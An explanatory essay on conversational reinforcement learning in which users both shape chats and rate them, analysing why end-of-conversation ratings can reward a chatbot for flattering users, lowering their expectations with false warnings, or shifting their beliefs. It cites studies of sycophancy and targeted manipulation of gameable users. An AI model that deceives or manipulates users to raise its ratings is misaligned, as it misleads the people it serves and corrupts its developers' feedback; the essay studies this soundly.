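# The user as both environment and evaluator in conversational reinforcement learning

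## What does it mean for the user to be both environment and evaluator?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts it so that whatever led to a high reward becomes more likely. Chatbot developers rely heavily on this method, and much of the reward they use comes from people's opinions of what the chatbot wrote. These people are sometimes hired readers who took no part in the conversation, and sometimes users who talked with the chatbot and then pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A user who rates their own conversation is both environment and evaluator, because their replies are part of the world the chatbot acts on and they also judge how well it acted.

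### A refund, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Suppose a woman asks a shop's chat assistant to refund a kettle that arrived cracked. The assistant apologises and asks for the order number, which she sends. It replies that the refund will reach her card within five days, and she presses thumbs-up and closes the window.

Each message from the assistant is an *action*. The *state* is the situation in which the assistant has to act, which for a chatbot includes at least the conversation so far. The *policy* assigns a probability, in each state, to every message the assistant might send. In a modern chatbot, the language model itself is the policy. The *transition* is the step from one state to the next, and here the customer supplies it by sending the order number. A curt demand for the number might have left the assistant with an angry customer and no number. The transition is also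 partly random, since different customers answer the same message in different ways. The thumbs-up is the *reward*, which a developer might code as 1, with −1 for a thumbs-down and 0 for no rating.

The goal of training is to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from a given action onward. Developers often reduce the weight of later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor γ (a number from 0 to 1) for each turn of delay. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that follow the assistant's first and second messages, the return for the first message is r₁ + γr₂. In the refund chat, r₁ is 0 and r₂ is 1, so the request for the order number has a return of 0.9 with γ = 0.9 and a return of 0 with γ = 0.

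The *horizon* is the number of future turns whose rewards count when training strengthens an action. At a horizon of zero, the thumbs-up strengthens only the final message, about the five days. At a horizon of one or more, it also strengthens the earlier apology and request. An *end-of-conversation reward* is a single score, given after the last turn, that the developer credits to every turn in the conversation.

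In reinforcement learning, the *environment* is everything outside the system that the system cannot change at will. In the textbook scheme, the environment returns a new state and a reward after each action, so one person can supply both without breaking any formal rule. The difficulty is the kind of reward a person gives. Nathan Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning developed on the assumption that the same action in the same state earns the same reward, whereas human preferences drift with experience. One of Lambert's teaching examples is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The thermostat can change the room's temperature but not the rule that awards the point.

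The person who receives a chatbot's messages is also the one applying the rule. The customer's mood, her expectations of the shop and what she now believes about her refund can all affect which button she presses, and the assistant observes none of them directly. Together with her preferences, they make up her *user state*, written θ, which is everything in her mind that affects her rating.

### How human feedback usually enters training

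In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rater does not take part in the conversation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes what became the standard recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT and then, with small changes, for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them typed by customers trying out OpenAI's models, a contractor ranked four to nine candidate answers.

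The researchers used these rankings to fit a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They fitted it so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one a person would prefer. If the answers score r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 percent. This is the Bradley–Terry model of rankings, the common choice according to the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

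Reinforcement learning begins only then, and no human takes part in it. The procedure draws a prompt, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The InstructGPT researchers also subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had started with. Specialists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, because each episode consists of one choice and one reward. Lambert lists the lack of a next step among the main differences from ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's answer doesn't affect the next prompt, so there are no transitions, and the horizon is usually a single step, although developers can also model a conversation of several turns as a longer problem.

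A contractor in this scheme is an *outside rater*, a person or model that scores a conversation without having taken part in it. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that because the contractors had not written the prompts, they could misjudge what a customer wanted. The customer in the refund chat would know whether she cared more about the money or an apology, but a contractor reading it would have to guess.

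### Environment, evaluator, beneficiary

That advantage is a good reason to ask the user. It also brings together three roles that are easy to confuse because the customer in the refund chat holds all three.

A user who wants her money back, and who presses a button that sets the assistant's reward, has three roles. She is part of the environment because her replies affect what the assistant faces next. She is the evaluator because she sets the reward. She is also the beneficiary, the person the system is meant to help. A person in the conversation who also supplies the reward is a *participant rater*. This term covers the environment and evaluator roles, whether or not the rater is also the beneficiary.

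Even when the evaluator and the beneficiary are the same person, her rating may not reflect whether she benefited. A customer who is promised a refund rates the chat that day, but finds out up to five days later whether the refund came. If the promise was false, she gave a high rating to a chat that harmed her, and the training data doesn't record the harm unless someone goes back to ask her.

Whoever builds or pays for the system also partly decides who counts as the beneficiary. OpenAI's researchers gave the example of a business customer that wants a model to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which those people may not want. A shop might likewise prefer an assistant that talks customers out of refunds. One can identify the environment and evaluator more objectively, by checking in the training set-up whose words came next and whose score the procedure used.

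### Who fills the roles in practice

Four set-ups cover most of the published work.

| Set-up | Environment | Evaluator | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators read and compare answers | No one; the prompt is fixed | The annotator | Whoever wrote the prompt |
| Annotators chat with the model and rate it | The annotator | The same annotator | Future users |
| Real users rate a product | The user | The same user | The same user, if the developer so intends |
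| Simulated users | A program | The same program, or a separate one | Future users |

InstructGPT is an example of the set-up in the top row. At about the same time, Anthropic had its annotators talk to the model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with the model, asking for help with any text-based task. At each of the model's turns, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons.

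These workers were participant raters of a limited sort, since they judged one turn at a time and their choices reached the model only through a fitted preference model, much as at OpenAI. But for about five weeks, the researchers updated the model roughly weekly on fresh comparisons and had the workers talk to each new version, so their choices in one round helped shape the model they talked to in the next.

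The workers were even less closely tied to the beneficiary, since a person paid to ask for help may not need any. For a separate dataset, the researchers had workers try to provoke harmful replies and pick the *more* harmful of the two. These choices were the opposite of what a beneficiary would want, so the researchers had to account for this in training. In the ordinary conversations, they told workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

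One person could chat while another rates the replies. Lambert mentions an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy (the habit of telling people what they want to hear). But a conversation has to continue in real time, so if the person chatting may not choose between replies, someone else must be available to do so at every turn. This pushes developers who collect data over several turns towards raters who also take part in the conversation.

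A real user who rates a model's replies is already both environment and evaluator. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give three reasons why companies are attracted to training on this feedback: the data is free, satisfied users are good for business, and users' own ratings allow a model to adapt to each of them. A user who presses thumbs-up rates one reply without seeing an alternative, so the comparison method of standard RLHF does not apply directly. Williams and colleagues therefore used a training method designed for single labelled examples.

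The practice has reached a widely used product, ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The post describes training that scores single responses to prompts, so it does not establish that a rating late in a conversation ever reinforced the messages before it.

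Researchers use simulated users, programs that play the user, because trial and error on live people is slow and sometimes harmful. A simulated user can be the environment, the evaluator, or both. Williams and colleagues built four kinds of conversation. In two of them, therapy-style talk and political questions, the simulated user rated the assistant's reply and wrote no further messages. In the third, where the assistant tries to book a ticket, one language model wrote the user's later messages and also gave the feedback. In the fourth, where the user asks for advice about something risky, one model wrote the messages and a different model gave the ratings.

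Other designers deliberately separate the roles. *UserRL* (2025), a framework for training assistants on simulated conversations, instructs one simulated user to respond "only as the person seeking help, not as an evaluator", and uses separate instructions for scoring.

Having the user act as both environment and evaluator creates a problem only when the rating depends on something in the user that the conversation can change. In *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016), the agent asks questions to work out which item a simulated user is looking for, then returns a ranked list. The simulated user answers the questions and also gives the reward at the end. A formula sets that reward: 2 points if the right item tops the list, falling in equal steps to 0.4 for fifth place, −1 for failure, and −0.1 for every turn taken. The simulated user has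 no mood or expectations that the agent could influence to raise its score.

### The 1999 formulation

Researchers described this structure long before language models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Singh, Kearns and colleagues (1999), who worked on telephone dialogue systems at AT&T Labs, described a then-recent approach that treated dialogue as a Markov decision process. This is a formal model with states, actions, transitions and rewards, in which the next step depends only on the present state and action. They wrote that "the population of users defines the stochastic environment", where stochastic means governed by chance. The system's utterances and database queries were the actions, and the state was the entire dialogue so far.

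They define a transition as the probability, across all the users who might be calling, that a given action at a given point in the dialogue brings both a particular response and a particular reward. In their experiments with TOOT, a system for looking up train times, the reward also came from the callers. Each person answered a survey after the call, and the last turn of the dialogue received +1 if they would use the system again, 0 for "maybe" and −1 if they would not. Every other turn received 0. This was an end-of-conversation reward from a participant rater, more than twenty years before ChatGPT.

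Because the state is the record of the dialogue, the formulation leaves out the caller's frame of mind, except as part of the chance variation between callers. Singh and colleagues did count signs of trouble in a call, such as silences and requests for help, which is the closest they came to θ. If the system annoyed a caller and the caller rated it lower as a result, their model would treat that caller as an unlucky draw from the population.

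The omission may have mattered little for a system that read out train times, but a chatbot that converses at length on any subject has far more ways to affect the person who will rate it. It can earn the refund customer's thumbs-up by getting her the refund, or by putting her in a mood to rate generously whether or not the money comes. The question is whether and when training on her ratings favours the second route, and whether systems trained this way have learned to take it.

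## Why does a rating at the end of a conversation reward shaping the user earlier?

The training procedure receives only the rating, so it cannot separate the quality of the help from the user's frame of mind when she rated it. An opening that makes the help slightly worse can therefore earn more reward than one that starts on the task immediately, if it improves the user's attitude enough to raise the rating overall.

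### Two paths to one rating

Let q be how well the assistant helped and m how favourably disposed the user is when she reaches the rating button, both from 0 to 1. Here m covers only the part of her user state θ that doesn't depend on what happened with the kettle, such as goodwill, a flattered mood or low expectations. Her pleasure at getting her money back counts under q. The rating is then R = f(q, m).

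Suppose the shop's assistant opens the refund chat with a false warning that claims for cracked goods often take a month and that the shop rejects many of them. The customer now expects trouble, so when the assistant later tells her that the money will arrive within five days, she is delighted and presses thumbs-up, although the refund is no bigger or faster than it would have been without the warning. The warning also makes the assistant somewhat less helpful, because a few customers give up before sending their order number. It therefore affects the rating through q, by putting some customers off, and through m, by lowering what the others expect.

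For small changes, the effect of the opening on the rating is roughly a sum:

change in R ≈ (weight of q in the rating × change in q) + (weight of m in the rating × change in m)

The developer sees only the total rating, not how much of it came from helping the user and how much from shaping the user earlier in the conversation. A thumbs-up after a faster refund and one after a false warning both enter the training data as a 1.

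*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) draws this structure as a diagram. Arrows run from the system's action to the reward, both through ordinary facts and through "delicate" state, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs. A system can have an incentive to control such a state only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that state to the reward. The chain doesn't guarantee an incentive. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that at least one set of numbers on such a diagram produces one, so whether a particular system has the incentive depends on the numbers in its case.

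### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a thumbs-up is 0.2 + 0.5q + 0.3m. The reward is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, so the average reward equals this chance. A plain opening that asks for the order number gives q = 0.8 and leaves the customer with m = 0.5. An opening that uses that space to flatter the customer or lower their expectations gives q = 0.7 and m = 1.0. In the last column below, an outside rater replaces the customer, and the rater's own disposition, m, stays at 0.5 whichever conversation they read.

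| Opening | q | m | Customer's chance of thumbs-up | Outside rater's chance of thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Flattery or lowered expectations | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Plain, with better help | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The customer rates the shaping opening above the plain one, 0.85 to 0.75, while the outside rater prefers the plain one, 0.75 to 0.70. Both raters judge the same help, so the order flips only because the customer's disposition changed and the outside rater's did not. The bottom row also earns 0.85 from the customer. If only her ratings count, an assistant gains the same 0.10 by solving her problem better or by making her easier to please.

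Shaping raises the rating whenever 0.3 times the gain in m exceeds 0.5 times the loss in q. In the example, m is 0.5 higher with the shaping opening, which adds 0.15 to the rating, and q is 0.1 lower, which subtracts 0.05. The difference is the 0.10 in the table. With the same gain in m, the shaping opening would still tie with the plain one if it cut the help (q) from 0.8 to 0.5. If flattery takes no room away from the help, any gain in m raises the rating.

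### How the reward reaches the first message

Training can strengthen an opening that shapes the user even if the assistant does not study the user or plan several messages ahead. The standard formula for this kind of training shows why.

Let φ be the model's adjustable parameters and J the average reward over all conversations. The probability of a particular conversation is the product, in order, of the chance that a customer in this mood turns up, the chance that the model writes its first message, the chance that she replies and feels as she does, the chance of the model's second message, and so on. Raising J requires its gradient, ∇J, which measures how J changes when φ changes slightly.

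Two steps of calculus turn this into something a developer can compute. The change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The gradient therefore splits into one term for each factor in the product. The customer's factors do not contain φ, since changing the model's parameters does not change how a given customer in a given mood reacts to a given message. Their terms are zero, which leaves

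∇J = average over conversations of R × [∇log π(a₁|s₁) + ∇log π(a₂|s₂) + … + ∇log π(a_T|s_T)]

where π(a₁|s₁) is the probability the model gives to its first message, a₁, given the conversation so far, s₁, and T is the number of its messages. Each term in the brackets is the direction in which to move φ to make one message more likely. R multiplies all of them. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through these steps in full, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has the same cancellation. A thumbs-up after the last message pushes up the probability of the opening by the same rule as the probability of the goodbye.

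The customer no longer appears in the bracket, but she still affects the average, because her reactions determine which conversations end in a 1. Her mood affects the average whether or not the model represents it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the parallel case of a robot that cannot tell its speed from a single camera image, though its speed affects where it goes next. Similarly, the assistant sees the transcript but not the customer's mood. The formula still works because π depends only on what the assistant sees.

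Shen and colleagues call it a defect of this formula that one score credits every action equally, whatever each contributed. The usual first step toward better credit assignment, or working out which messages deserve the reward, is to stop crediting a message for rewards that came before it. This changes nothing when the only reward comes at the end of the conversation, after every message, so the incentive to shape the user earlier remains.

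A more refined method compares the result after each message with the average result from the same point in the conversation. If the model opens with shaping in 10 percent of chats, the average chance of a thumbs-up is 0.76. The shaping opening then scores 0.09 above average and the plain opening 0.01 below. This credit is accurate because the shaping opening causes more thumbs-ups, so more precise credit assignment would reinforce it with less noise.

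The model needs to understand very little for this to happen, as an even simpler training scheme shows. Suppose the developer keeps only the conversations that ended in a thumbs-up, trains the next version to imitate them, and repeats. Conversations with shaping openings get a thumbs-up 85 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for plain openings. If shaping openings make up 10 percent of all conversations at the start, they make up about 11.2 percent of the ones the developer keeps. If each version imitates perfectly, the ratio of shaping to plain openings grows by a factor of 0.85/0.75, or about 13 percent, each round, and shaping openings are in the majority after 18 rounds. If the developer uses the outside rater's scores instead, the ratio shrinks, and shaping openings make up about 3 percent of conversations after 18 rounds.

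Biologists describe selection in the same way, using a formula called the Price equation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives this equation for language models. If a trait is visible in the text, its frequency changes in one training step by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplied each output's probability. The equation has no term for what the model was trying to do. In the first round above, training multiplies the probability of shaping openings by about 1.12 and that of plain openings by about 0.99, which gives the rise of 1.2 percentage points.

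### Five conditions

The gain from shaping in the worked example is one case of a more general expression:

gain = c × (w × Δm − 0.5 × L − d)

Here Δm is how far the opening moves the user's disposition, w is the weight of that disposition in the rating, L is the help lost, c is the share of the final reward that the training procedure credits to the opening, and d is whatever the user takes off her rating if she notices. The example had Δm = 0.5, w = 0.3, L = 0.1, c = 1 and d = 0, which gives 0.10. The incentive exists only if all of the following hold:

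1. The conversation can move the user state (Δm is above zero).
2. The rating depends on the user state (w is above zero).
3. Early turns get credit for the rating (c is above zero).
4. Shaping costs less reward than it earns (w × Δm is more than 0.5 × L).
5. The user does not notice the shaping and mark it down by enough to cancel the profit (d is small).

*The user's state does not change.* Some customers arrive furious and stay furious. For them, the shaping opening gives 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.70, and the plain one scores higher. Some kinds of influence also need more time than a conversation has. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that during training a system cannot try out a form of influence that takes more steps than its horizon allows. A shop assistant might lower a customer's standards over a year of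 disappointing service, but not in a two-message chat.

*The rating does not depend on the user state.* If the shop gave the reward when its accounts recorded the refund, w would be zero and lowering the customer's expectations would not raise the reward. The same is true of simulated users that compute their score from a fixed formula. Shaping can still become more common by accident if the messages that contain it tend to be better for some other reason.

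Soubki and colleagues tested a case like this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They gave it arithmetic questions with four answer options and a hint naming one of them, and rewarded only correct answers. The share of hints that were right varied across training runs from 10 to 90 percent. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The reward didn't depend on following hints, but following them had been correlated with being right. A flattering style could spread in the same way if the flattering replies in the training data also happened to be the competent ones.

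At a horizon of zero, early turns get no credit, so c is zero for the opening. *UserRL* describes several ways of spreading reward over turns, including one that gives every turn the same reward and another that gives each turn the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. Both credit the opening, and discounting makes that credit smaller without changing its sign. With γ = 0.9, an opening ten turns before the rating gets 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the reward. The advantage of an opening that shapes the user shrinks by the same factor but doesn't disappear.

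A short horizon doesn't reliably stop a learner from acting for later reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a learner play the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. They set the discount factor to zero so that only the present reward counted. Cooperating would have helped the learner's future self, but defecting gave more immediate reward, and the researchers wanted it to defect.

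The ordinary learners in the experiment generally behaved as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several learners in parallel and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. With this loop, many learners cooperated with their future selves, because it selected them based on results that accumulated over time. A chatbot developer runs a similar outer loop when they score messages one at a time but release whichever version gets the best ratings at the end of conversations.

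*Shaping lowers q too much.* An opening that raised m to 1.0 while cutting q to 0.4 would have a 0.70 chance of a thumbs-up, which is lower than the plain opening's. Influence can also reduce the system's reward later. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender earns a higher reward at first by showing clickbait, but its users become disillusioned and the reward falls. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. A longer horizon helps in this case because the reward falls while the system is still collecting it. It would not help with the customer who finds out after five days that no refund is coming, because that conversation has already ended.

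A single rating at the end also misses what the user disliked earlier. Our customer disliked the false warning when she read it, and a reward after each turn would have recorded this. Instead, she gives the only rating at the end, when she is relieved. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to letting a person judge everything that happened from their final state of mind. They argue that this leaves a system free to influence the person, because none of the earlier evaluations count.

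Many people dislike flattery when they recognise it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) includes simulated raters who do. For conversations about politics, the instructions describe a user who wants balance and dislikes answers that uncritically side with her, and a language model predicts what rating she would give, from 1 to 10.

In the worked example, suppose that noticing the trick lowers a customer's chance of pressing thumbs-up by 0.4. Shaping then lowers the average chance of a thumbs-up once more than a quarter of customers notice. But the average is the right test only if the assistant treats everyone alike. If the conversation contains clues about who is likely to notice, training can strengthen shaping only for customers who are unlikely to. Williams and colleagues built their simulated therapy clients with this in mind. They gave some clients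 backgrounds that implied they were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot, and called these clients *gameable*, meaning that the chatbot could get positive feedback from them by harmful means.

### What follows from an incentive

If all five conditions hold, there is an *influence incentive*, meaning every policy that maximises the reward changes the user state compared with a system that does nothing. The incentive is a property of the reward and the people who supply it, so its existence doesn't show whether any particular model shapes its users.

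Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the reward. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, that learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. A learner can fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of limited data, limited capacity or bad luck, or because it first learns an easier way to raise the reward.

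The imitation scheme above can only spread shaping openings that the model already writes. It started with them in 10 percent of chats. If the model had never written one, the developer would have had none to keep, and the share would have stayed at zero. Soubki and colleagues found the same in a toy version of training with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They attached an invented trait to some of the answers, and it became more common where it went with higher reward and less common where it went with lower reward. If no answer had the trait, its frequency could not change. This is weak protection for a chatbot. Compliments and cautious promises are common in the human writing that language models learn from, so a model will produce some of them before reward training begins.

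A model can shape its users without intending to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would gain from controlling something. The two-path argument supports only a claim about control incentives. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model to ask when training favours reasoning about how to get reward over habits that earn high reward without such reasoning. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes the reasoning more likely to emerge. The false warning could be a habit of this kind, learned because chats that began with it ended in high ratings.

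How strongly a given reward pushes a model toward a trait is a separate, empirical question, and general tools for measuring this are new. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common and tests it on several models and training set-ups.

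The argument also does not show that influence is bad. A tutor who clears up a student's confusion changes the student's beliefs, and a good therapist changes a client's mood. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main reason to build teaching assistants and therapy chatbots. Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent preference changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

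Suppose the shop in the refund chat actually takes a month to process most claims and rejects many of them. The warning is then true, and a considerate assistant would give it. It lowers the customer's expectations just as the false warning did and raises m by the same amount. The formula 0.2 + 0.5q + 0.3m does not depend on whether the warning was true.

The reward can even discourage good influence. Suppose the assistant has to tell her that her guarantee has expired and that she will need to claim from the manufacturer instead. If the news lowers m from 0.5 to 0.3, the reward falls by 0.06, and the news has to raise q by 0.12 to make up for it. But reassurance raises m at once, whether or not it is justified. A tutor's correction has the same disadvantage as the bad news if it leaves a student better informed but a little deflated.

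## Do mood, expectations and beliefs formed during a conversation change the rating at its end?

The incentive to shape a user exists only if a conversation can change their state of mind and their rating reflects that state. The worked example assumed both by setting Δm to 0.5 and w to 0.3. Psychologists have studied related questions since the 1980s, mostly by asking people to judge their lives, a medical procedure or the experience of holding a hand in cold water. Later experiments with chatbots more closely resemble the refund chat.

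### Mood

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, reports the best-known test of whether a passing mood affects an unrelated judgment. In one experiment, 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail and rated their satisfaction with life. In another, the researchers interviewed 84 people on sunny or rainy days. In both, people in a good mood reported more satisfaction with life than people in a bad one.

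The researchers also led some participants to attribute their feelings to something temporary and unrelated to their lives in general. Bad moods then stopped lowering the ratings, but good moods had the same effect as before. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their current feelings as evidence about whatever they are judging, and that people who feel bad look harder for the cause. If this holds for chatbots, a user cheered up by flattery is unlikely to ask why she is in a good mood.

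The weather result has not held up. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) points out that the original effect was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the roughly 1.5-point gap between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed. Weather made essentially no difference to life satisfaction in an Australian survey with 90,000 observations. An American sample of one million also showed no effect, even on unusually sunny or cloudy days.

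Schwarz replied that the 1983 study was about misattributed mood, and that the large surveys never measured mood. Simonsohn agrees that the theory could still be right. The failed replications show that ordinary weather doesn't change life satisfaction, but they didn't test moods that someone creates on purpose, as in the experiment with the 61 students. That experiment is closer to what a chatbot could do, since a chatbot can ask about a happy memory or compliment the user. But the study was small, and its participants rated their lives rather than a service.

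"How satisfied are you with your life?" is a vague question, so mood can influence the answer. The refund customer can base the rating on whether the assistant arranged the refund. Mood probably matters more when a conversation has no result to check, as with companionship or relationship advice.

### The last moments

A rating at the end also depends on how people sum up an experience with several parts. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in the water for the same 60 seconds and then for 30 more while it warmed to about 15°C, which most still found painful but less so. Given the choice of which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

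The better ending seems to explain the choice. Of the 21 students who felt a clear drop in discomfort at the end, 17 preferred the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a second version of the experiment, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

These results fit what psychologists call the *peak-end rule*. People judge a past episode largely by its most intense and final moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Kahneman and colleagues did not claim that only these moments count, and they suspected that the opening moments dominate some memories.

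Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea on 682 patients having a colonoscopy. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the colonoscope in place for up to three minutes before taking it out. This made the examination slightly longer but its final minutes less painful, at 1.7 on a ten-point scale against 2.5 for the other patients. The patients with the gentler ending later rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, and the others rated theirs at 4.9.

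That difference is real but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely patients' ratings varied). Patients' average pain predicted their later rating better than their pain in the last three minutes did, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.33 respectively (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

In the wider literature, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (*All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between how people felt at the peak and end of an experience and how they later judged it. Their average feeling across the experience predicted the judgment about as well. Their feeling at the start predicted it less well, and the length of the experience hardly predicted it at all.

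Most chats are also milder than the experiences in the classic experiments. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the conditions under which the peak-end rule weakens. The evidence is thinner for pleasant experiences than for painful ones, and in studies of whole days and of holidays, people's average feeling predicted their later rating best. A working session with a chatbot is more like the demanding mental task in *Mental effort and discomfort* than like a colonoscopy, and in that study the average, the peak and the end each explained part of the later rating.

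The influence of peaks and ends also depends on when and how people are asked. Li and colleagues cite a study in which peaks and ends were good predictors of judgments after short delays but weaker predictors after longer ones, with the change coming somewhere between three and seven weeks. Chatbot users rate within seconds or minutes, which is a short delay by this standard. Back (2025) found that peak and end effects on ratings of well-being depended on whether the question was global or more specific, and a thumbs-up button is about as global as a question can be.

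The peak-end rule alone mainly gives an assistant a reason to finish well, such as with a warm goodbye or good news saved for last. An early message raises the rating through this rule only if it makes the peak or the end feel better. The false warning in the refund chat does this by setting up relief that the customer feels just before rating.

### Expectations

The customer's relief depends on what she had expected. In 1980 the marketing researcher Richard Oliver proposed that a buyer's satisfaction depends both on what they expected and on how far the experience exceeded or fell short of it. This is the expectancy-disconfirmation model, and a simple version of it is:

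satisfaction = a × expectation + b × (experience − expectation)

The first term, which psychologists call assimilation, pulls the judgment toward what the person expected. The second term, called contrast, raises the rating after a pleasant surprise and lowers it after a disappointment. Lowering the expectation by one point changes satisfaction by b − a, so it raises the rating only if contrast is stronger than assimilation. In the 1990s, the survey for the telephone email agent ELVIS already asked callers whether the agent had behaved as they expected.

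Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested which effect is stronger for a chatbot. They told participants that a travel-planning bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A fifth group got no description. Everyone then planned a trip with the bot, but customer-support workers typed its replies without knowing which description each participant had seen. The researchers excluded participants who suspected that a person was answering, leaving 140.

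People who expected a less competent bot rated it higher after the conversation, which is a contrast effect. Those who had read that the bot was a toddler or a teenager rated its usability at 4.02 out of 5, against 3.58 for those who had read that it was an executive or a professional. The first group was also more willing to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations). The researchers found no significant differences between the groups in the kinds of words used in the chats, so the descriptions seem to have changed the ratings without changing the conversations much.

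The results for warmth favored assimilation. People were more willing to cooperate with a bot described as warm (4.23 against 3.85), but the description did not significantly affect their willingness to keep using it.

A second experiment described the bot at five levels of competence, with about 20 people per description. Willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional, but none of the intermediate descriptions, such as "middle schooler", raised it substantially. A mild disclaimer from a chatbot might therefore do very little. The false refund warning is more extreme, since it makes an expected refund doubtful.

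Low expectations also make people less interested in trying a chatbot. In a third experiment, people who only read the descriptions were about half as interested in trying a low-competence bot (an average of 1.5 out of 5, against 2.95). A chatbot that lowers expectations in its first message largely avoids this problem, because the user has already opened the chat. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that designers advertise a competent agent and have it mention early in the conversation that it is still learning. They did not test this suggestion. In their own study, the researchers gave the descriptions before the chat began, rather than having the bot give them.

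Criticizing a product beforehand can also lower its rating. The same paper cites an experiment in which people rated an interactive system higher after reading a positive review of it and lower after reading a negative one. To get a higher rating, a chatbot would have to lower the right expectation. In the refund chat, that means telling the customer that the shop is slow, because she might give a lower rating to an assistant that called itself incompetent.

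### Beliefs

Chatbots can change other beliefs besides expectations about refunds. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) studied 1,035 people in the United States and Britain who wanted everyday advice. Each participant chose a question, such as whether to start investing, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, such as that investing more money, even at high risk, is generally beneficial. They then exchanged five to ten turns with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. For some participants, the researchers had secretly told the model to steer them toward either a harmful aim or a helpful one.

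The ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting moves up and down alike, and a smaller repeat with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same figure. The median change was close to zero, so roughly as many people moved up as down, and some of the movement may come from people placing the slider differently the second time. The study shows that beliefs can change during a short chat, but it is weaker evidence that a chatbot can move them in a chosen direction.

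Belief change was also hard to detect from the text. The researchers ran four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on the conversations, and almost none of the scores predicted how far a person's belief had moved. The best predictor, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with belief change.

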